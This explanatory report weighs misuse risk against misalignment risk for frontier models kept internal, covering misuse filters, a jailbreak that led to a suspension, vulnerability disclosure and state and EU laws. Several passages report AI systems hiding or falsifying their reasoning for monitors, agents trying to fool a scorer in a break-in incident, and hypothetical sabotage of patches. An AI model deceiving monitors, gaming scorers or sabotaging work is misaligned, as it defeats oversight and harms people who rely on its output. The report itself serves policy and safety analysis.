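In April Anthropic thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had made generally available before. By then Anthropic had built filters that it was willing to rely on, though it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model could cause serious damage without them. When a filter caught a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the filters strictly, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

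Three days after the launch, the government ordered the suspension, using export controls to enforce it. The government was responding to a jailbreak, a prompting technique that bypasses the model's safeguards, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the order after Anthropic added a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

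The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the clearest case so far of misuse limiting a released model. By contrast, OpenAI shut down a research model in July because of the model's own behaviour. Comparing the two makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a government ordered the limit on Fable 5, while OpenAI chose to shut down its model. Anthropic might never have withdrawn Fable 5 without the order.

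The suspension also did little to slow research. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay published while the models were unavailable, argues that a proper pause would restrain development of the next model, whereas this order withdrew the last one after its release. Anthropic had Model 2 by 15 July, two weeks after the order ended.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names, as their predecessors were. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

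When a Fable user asks about hacking or biology, filters may send the request to a weaker model. In most of Anthropic's applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable is good enough in these fields that people could misuse it to make biological weapons or launch wide-reaching cyberattacks. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 ten weeks earlier, so the filters now have more hacking ability to restrict.

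There is some evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 before its release in September, and it gave the hacking filters a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. After the June failure, Anthropic was able to block the technique involved almost completely.

Other evidence is less comforting. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the fallback model. The filters served their main purpose in those tests by keeping attackers from the strongest model, but diverting a request can send it to a model that is easier to manipulate. For almost a year, a setting also switched off the biology filters for 50,000 contractors,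 and nobody noticed because testing the filters themselves would not have caught it.

Monitoring also has a gap. Anthropic now keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, but eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without this retention until Anthropic finishes a system for monitoring data that stays with the customer.

How good do the filters have to be? In the earlier invented example, 100 million customers make ten serious attempts a year. Suppose that without filters a fifth of those would succeed, the same share as inside the company, and that the expected rate of misalignment is 0.01 a year.

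| Share of attempts that filters stop | Expected successful misuses a year | Compared with misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 200 times as large |
| 95% | 0.1 | 10 times as large |
| 99% | 0.02 | Twice as large |
| 99.5% | 0.01 | Equal |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | A fifth as large |

Misuse would still be the larger risk here even if filters stopped 99% of attempts. An "attempt" in the table is a whole campaign by a determined person, who can rephrase a blocked request as often as they like. If a filter lets through 1% of messages at random, someone who tries 20 times has about an 18% chance of getting at least one past it. A single answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, which lowers the risk, but Anthropic's published block rates still can't be used directly in the left-hand column.

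### Customers dislike the filters

Filters that wrongly block harmless work drive away customers, so the commercial pressure to release a model becomes pressure to loosen its safeguards after release. In July, Fable 5's users complained that the model had become worse after the suspension. An outside benchmarking firm found that the weights had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, according to paddo. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because Fable's hacking filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. On a related test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 is only 0.7 points behind Mythos 5.2.

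*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology filters' interventions by about 85% in August, though the filters still blocked virology and toxicology. With the September models, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares.

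Fewer interventions need not mean weaker protection, because most of the requests that the filters caught were presumably harmless, and a better filter can let those through while still blocking the harmful ones. But one of the September changes did loosen a restriction by letting any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, as the smaller Opus 5 already allowed. In April, Anthropic had given the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws as its reason for not releasing Mythos Preview. Defenders need that ability too, so the change may be right. Even so, it shows that an ability that justified withholding a model in spring can become an ordinary product feature by autumn.

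### The debate over keeping models inside

On 24 November Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their strongest models, and that the debate over keeping models internal also covered whether to train new ones at all. Mills's sources said that the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

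Researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

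Anthropic's answer accepts that a model can be dangerous with no outside users, which is close to the central premise of the argument about misalignment. The company already expected sabotage by models to come mostly from internal use. If the sources are right that the companies struggle to control these models in tests, keeping the models internal would remove most of the misuse but leave the problem that worries the sources most.

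Mills's sources, more than two dozen people, may not be typical of two companies with thousands of employees. People who think a release is reasonable also have less reason to call a journalist. The fear that profit will win is easier to check against the companies' record. So far they have delayed models, but neither seems to have permanently given up one it had meant to sell. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for a few months and then sold a stronger model. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August and was selling it by the autumn.

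Delaying a release can even help a developer's business. In April, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the restricted release of Mythos Preview had brought Anthropic closer to some of the world's largest companies. So the delay is not good evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety. The eventual release is not good evidence of bad faith either, because the company built filters first.

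Mills describes a compromise in which developers would keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would buy the model's work without being able to prompt it freely. If the products were narrow enough, this would reduce the risk of outsiders misusing the shared weights. It would also give the developer the exclusive use that Stix and colleagues worried about, but for safety reasons.

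### How long a model stays internal-only

GPT-4 stayed inside OpenAI for about six months, while Claude Mythos Preview was internal-only in the strict sense for six weeks. With new versions now arriving every ten to twelve weeks, a reasonable guess is that a model the developer intends to sell stays internal for six weeks to six months.

The period of internal use is short compared with the time the model then spends on sale. In the invented example, the expected harm from misalignment over 15 weeks of internal use is about 0.003. Once the model is public, misuse would match that total in about 11 days if filters stop 95% of attempts. If they stop 99.9%, it would take nearly a year and a half, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times. So for a model that will be released, the argument applies to a short early period, and the quality of the filters determines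 which risk is greater over the model's whole life.

Some models never go on sale, and the argument could apply to them for as long as anyone uses them. But their advantage over public products still fades. Model 2's lead of about a month on Anthropic's general index has probably disappeared, since the company has released two newer versions of Mythos. Its larger lead on diagnosing research problems may have lasted longer.

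Even though individual models get released, a leading developer almost always has a model that only its own staff can use, and it is usually the developer's most capable. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, for example, it already had or would soon have Model 2. The argument therefore keeps applying to the newest model, about which there is always the least evidence. If the employees who want to end public releases prevail, the argument would apply to the same model for years.

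## Can a model's research results enable misuse when the model stays inside?

Outsiders who cannot access a model can still use its research results, such as a published proof, a report of a software flaw or a dataset. Once these results leave the company, the model's filters and access limits have no effect on how people use them.

The earlier misuse calculation leaves out misuse of published results because it counts only the 2,000 people with access to the model. Anyone can read a published result, including the members of the public who make ten serious attempts at harm each year in that invented example. If the model's published results raised each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, they would add 0.01 successes a year, equal to the expected rate of misalignment. If they raised it by a full point, the internal model would lead to as much misuse as the public product.

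Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can access a model directly and steer it, and that the risk is much lower when they receive a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. This is convincing for patches but less so for Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws. The tool is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own files, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks ownership.

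### Which results help a harmful user most

The table ranks results by how much work they leave for someone who wants to do harm but has no access to the model, from least to most.

| Result | What a harmful user still has to do | How defenders can respond |
|---|---|---|
| A working attack on a software flaw | Find a system that still has the flaw | Install a patch |
| A report of a flaw, without an attack | Write the attack, perhaps with a public model's help | Install a patch |
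| A dataset or smaller model derived from the internal one | Run it, or train another model on it | Very little, since nobody can recall the copies |
| A weakness in cryptography | Turn the mathematics into a practical attack | Switch to other methods, which takes years |
| A training method | Obtain chips, data and engineers | Very little |
| A design for a toxin or pathogen | Obtain materials, a laboratory and skill, and find out whether the design works | Control materials, and develop treatments or vaccines |
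| A proof in pure mathematics | Usually find a harmful use first | Usually nothing |

This order reflects the effort needed to misuse each result, not the damage it could do. A pathogen design is near the bottom because most people couldn't use it, but it could kill far more people than an attack on a company's website.

The danger of a dataset depends on its contents. Worked answers to ordinary coding problems would mostly help programmers, while a large set of worked hacking exercises could give a weaker model some of the internal model's hacking skill. The same problem arises when a company trains its products on an internal model's outputs.

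Training methods do harm less directly, by making other developers' models stronger, including models with no safeguards. Developers already keep many of these methods secret for commercial reasons, which probably limits this harm. Safety research can also strengthen other developers' models, because a better way of understanding a model may also show how to improve it. Far more people work on making models capable than on making them safe, so a finding useful for both may advance capabilities more than safety. But outside safety researchers cannot check or build on findings that stay secret.

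### Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

Software flaws are the best-documented case. Under Project Glasswing, partner organisations used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that most partners had each found hundreds within a month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

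For open-source software, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. A Claude model scans the code and lists candidate flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends some candidates straight to a project's maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for that.
3. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, write a patch and release it.
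4. Users install the patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the full technical details some weeks after the patch.

Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can later use it to check that Anthropic has not changed the report.

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard. They cover open-source flaws found by all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

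| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that own their code can move faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

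VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The dashboard and the ledger give different figures, but neither is evidence that maintainers are keeping up.

Anyone who stole a list of the unpatched flaws would have targets to attack without needing access to the model. At least 4,400 reported flaws had no known patch in November, and Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many others that they have not had the capacity to report. Limits on data transfers help protect the model's weights, but they would do little to protect a list small enough to email. Anthropic, the six firms and the maintainers of 680 projects each hold at least part of the list.

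### The race between patch and attack

As soon as a patch appears, outside attackers can start learning about the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic currently waits 45 days after a patch before publishing its own account of the flaw, so that users have time to update. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait to 30 days starting in January 2027.

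Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch every 20 days. This rate is invented.

| Days after the patch | Systems still unpatched | What attackers can study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The patch itself |
| 30 | 35% | Full details, under the new policy |
| 45 | 21% | Full details, under the old policy |
| 90 | 4% | Full details |

In this example, the new policy leaves about two-thirds more systems unpatched on the day Anthropic publishes. Public bodies may patch more slowly than the example assumes. Cal-CSIC notes that their patch cycles are long because taking their systems offline can seriously affect the public.

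Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to patch a flaw before it publishes it. The limit has been 90 days, and from January it will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping quiet no longer protects users for long. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation. They show two findings marked as duplicates in the ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, though Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so the duplicates may have built up more gradually.

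The shorter deadline could give attackers details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic already knows of some serious flaws that are past the old deadline, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days before publishing. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions, including a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress. That extension may not help an unpaid volunteer with several reports waiting.

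So far there is little evidence that attackers have benefited. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that careful disclosure works, or that attackers have not yet caught up. The counts include only public flaws and attacks that somebody noticed.

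### Proofs and cryptographic results

Most proofs do not enable misuse. Knowing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's unreleased model helped to produce does not, by itself, let anyone break into anything. Cryptography is different because it protects messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, so a new way of solving such a problem may itself be the core of an attack.

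On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic says its published set of papers on the lattice methods used in newer cryptographic systems is unrelated to these weaknesses.

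Defenders got a warning but not the details. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave organisations similar advice that day. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most secure web traffic and card payments, was at risk.

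The warning also helps attackers a little, since they now know that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. But organisations would not hurry through an expensive change without a reason, so some disclosure was probably unavoidable.

Outsiders have difficulty judging how serious the weaknesses are. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised a quick move to newer methods. The companies confirmed their findings two days later. Both accounts can be true because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers expect attacks to improve.

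Withholding cryptographic results protects people less completely than withholding software flaws, because a patch closes a flaw but new cryptography doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA's own work includes reading other countries' communications, so reporting a weakness to the government gives it to an organisation that could exploit it as well as defend against it.

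A developer can usually withhold a dangerous result and keep using the model that produced it. Misuse of research results could therefore do more harm than misalignment and still not be the risk that limits the model's use. Cryptography is a partial exception. Because they fear misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

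### Two earlier attempts to withhold results

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

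This plan depended on getting the details to health researchers who needed them, and nobody found a workable way to do that in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by June.

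A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a drug-discovery model that normally steered away from molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the team made it seek such molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The team did not make or test any of them, so many may be harmless or impossible to produce.

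Urbina and colleagues described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* but withheld the molecules. Withholding them gave less protection than it might seem, because the team had used public toxicity data and software similar to open-source tools. They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

The biosecurity board spent months on two papers, while Claude models produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws in a year. Leaving out the methods is also less effective now, because a reader can ask an AI model to suggest the missing steps, though developers' filters are partly meant to prevent this. If several companies' models can reach the same result, withholding it may gain only a few months. That delay can still help when defenders have time to act, as in cryptography, but it matters less when there is nothing to patch.

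An AI company can also decide alone whether to publish results on its own website or keep them secret, whereas journal editors and a government board could debate the H5N1 papers before publication. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". It calls for independent audits and more sharing of information, which can be done without releasing the model.

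### Can review before release solve the problem?

The usual reply is that a company can read a result before releasing it but cannot foresee everything a user will ask a public model. The company can also give defenders the result first, as it does with software flaws. Those flaws existed before the model found them, so fixing them leaves everyone safer. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos on the optimistic possibility that there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" for defenders to find and fix.

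This reply is strongest for software. A firm can test whether a flaw is real without harming anyone, and the software's owner has a reason to fix it. But checking is slow even for software. VulnCheck's figures show that Anthropic added about 11,800 candidate flaws between 8 September and 2 November, nearly twice as many as outside firms had reviewed since the project began. An unreviewed flaw usually stays secret, so the backlog mostly delays repairs and does not directly help attackers. The danger is that someone else finds the flaw before it is fixed.

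Judging results can be difficult too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from another Anthropic scanning service. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on outside firms' finding that 94% of reviewed flaws were real. The comparison is weak because nobody reviews the other service's findings before maintainers receive them, but it does suggest how much work reviewers save maintainers.

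Other results lack such a clear test. A reviewer deciding whether to publish a protein design or a training method has to guess what a skilled stranger could do with it, and testing the guess might require making something dangerous. Commercial competition also pushes companies to publish some results quickly, so a backlog of those results could lead to shallower reviews instead of longer delays.

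A review that misses a fixed share of dangerous results will miss more of them as output grows. Suppose 1 in 200 results would seriously help someone do harm, and reviewers catch 90% of those. A company that published 200 results a year would release one dangerous result every ten years. If it published 20,000 a year, it would release ten every year. The company could set a stricter limit for fields such as virology and let most other work through, so that reviewers focus on the work where a mistake would do the most harm. It could also use AI to review results as fast as AI produces them, but then it would have to trust the reviewing model.

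### Results that a model has sabotaged

A misaligned model could do harm through its research results even if no reader is malicious. It might, for example, write a patch that closes one flaw and opens another. Unlike the accurate results in the misuse cases above, which a person chooses to use for harm, a sabotaged result is defective and harms people who use it in good faith.

Misuse and sabotage need different checks. To prevent misuse, a reviewer asks what a hostile person could do with a correct result, and the remedy is to withhold or delay it. To detect sabotage, the reviewer tests whether the result does only what it should. A proof-checking program can rule out false steps in a proof, but it cannot determine whether the theorem would help someone break a code. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch that Claude Security suggests, which mainly guards against mistakes and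 sabotage.

Delaney and colleagues list three main harms from internal models: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse by people inside the company, and theft of the weights. None of these covers an outsider who misuses an honest published result, so a developer could report on all three and still overlook that risk.

Keeping results secret protects outsiders from both misuse and sabotage, but it does not protect the developer from sabotage. The company's staff and later models would still use the unpublished code and data, and fewer people would be able to notice a fault.

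## What do laws and company policies require for models used only inside?

California already regulates internal use of the strongest AI models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but it is unclear whether they apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its rules on internal use apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use,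 including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office accepts these summaries through a confidential portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An earlier draft of the law would have made the risk assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

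SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A model used only inside its developer therefore needs no such report. Access mainly for developing or evaluating a model doesn't count as deployment either, so having contractors rate a model's answers would not require a report.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

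An employee using an internal model to make a pathogen would fit this definition. An employee directing a model step by step through a hacking campaign might not, because a person would be supervising it. An executive quietly using a model to gain power probably would not. The law therefore covers both misuse and misalignment, but covers misuse by insiders less completely.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a foreign state had copied an internal model's weights.

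California said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The closest reporting category is a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, since many of the agents were trying to fool a scorer, although the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the incident it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

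The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. A company can also be penalized for breaking its own framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

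SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and share the complaints with executives every quarter, but need not share a complaint with an executive it accuses. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, although contractors may be the first to notice a problem with access outside the company.

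### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same rules on internal use as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows that the act differs from SB 53 mainly in reporting and enforcement.

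| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Regular reports on internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | None specifically for internal-only models |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
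| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York also requires large developers to register every two years with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, and may pass companies' summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident and employee reports, but does not mention passing on these summaries. The RAISE Act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, and it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

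Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which companies don't seem to do with models they use only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how the rules might still apply. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its own use. An explanatory passage adds that a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always connect the models they use internally to tools and company systems, so most of these models would qualify.

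The EU AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company speeding up its commercial AI development could not use this exemption. Their interpretation is plausible but untested. It also depends on the company using the system in the EU, so the Act might not cover a model used only by staff in California.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It is clearer than the Act about internal risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that its definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, and that it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also covers both misuse and misalignment, because it requires protection against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

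When a company places a model on the market, the Code requires a detailed report on the model's abilities, safeguards and uses, including its use in developing other models. For an internal-only model, regulators would mostly see a high-level framework describing the company's procedures, though they would also hear about serious incidents.

### Federal rules in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Because access depends on a release date, the framework doesn't seem to cover models that developers never plan to release. Its details might extend that coverage, but The Information reported in November that the administration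 was refusing to disclose information about it.

Congress could override state AI laws. A House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If federal rules replaced the state laws but applied only at release, companies would lose their clearest legal duties on internal use.

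An earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying noncompliant models, and it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company, so the ban would not apply to models used only inside.

### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these rules. The laws do not clearly define which internal systems they cover. They require assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also depend on companies for information.

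Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can still argue that a model its researchers use every day is an experiment and therefore not covered. New York's office could settle this by writing a rule once the state's law takes effect.

Fixed assessments also remain a problem because a company might add tools or further training to an internal model every day, and it decides for itself when the changes are large enough to matter. Quarterly reports cover some of these changes, but Claude Mythos Preview was internal-only for just six weeks. A report due every 13 weeks would have slightly less than an even chance of falling within a six-week period.

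There has been more progress on getting information. New York's register will identify the developers, though not their internal models. METR examined the strongest internal models at four companies this year, but only because the companies agreed. Kwon and Casper found that neither New York nor California had an independent way to check companies' summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

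### What company policies add

Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to follow its own framework but set no minimum standard for it. The protection these laws provide therefore depends on what companies choose to promise.

| Company | What starts with internal use | What starts at release | How it treats internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A short review before staff use a model, and risk reports that include unreleased models | Filters against misuse, and a system card | Mainly as a misalignment risk |
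| OpenAI | Safeguards during development for models rated "Critical", and monitoring of all work with tools | Safeguards for models rated "High" | As both in principle, but mainly as a misalignment risk in practice |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case for large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds | Safety cases for models that reach its other thresholds | Mainly as a misalignment risk, alongside theft of the weights |

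Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now at version 3.4, goes furthest in public reporting. When it introduced risk reports in February, Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months, and the August report covered Model 2 even though no outsider could use it. The review before internal use is much less extensive. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test the model's alignment before making it widely available to staff. The policy's controls against malicious employees apply only at a higher capability threshold.

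OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company as well as misaligned models. Its published procedures for internal use focus on misaligned models.

Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues note that the framework describes possible protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These protections address misalignment. The framework's main defence against insiders is securing the model's weights.

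### Two proposals for reporting

The laws leave companies to decide what a report on internal use contains. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A company would decide when to report by asking:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or uses a training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out? If not, it needs no special report.
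2. Has something invalidated the previous safety case, such as new abilities, wider permissions or a serious incident? If so, the company would update the case within 14 days.
3. If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company would send a routine update.

A helpful-only version would therefore need a report even if it were no more capable than the public model. The report would make separate safety cases covering the risks from misaligned models and from malicious insiders. It would include the strongest counterarguments and explain why any recommended evidence was missing.

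To pass, a company would argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. The same internal model would therefore become easier to justify if rivals released dangerous models.

Charnock and colleagues focus on specific facts that companies should disclose:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, and how much of the company's computing they use.
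- **Usage:** which tasks they do, and how long they work without a person steering them.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors them, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and how it handles incidents.

One proposal is for companies to report separately on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because they publish system cards only when they release a model. Under this proposal, companies that can't disclose everything should start with the behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, the gap in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

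None of those priorities covers who can use the model. Delaney and colleagues want companies to disclose this, but only to regulators. Even if companies adopted both proposals, the public would learn much more about misalignment than about misuse by insiders.

### Objections about secrecy and cost

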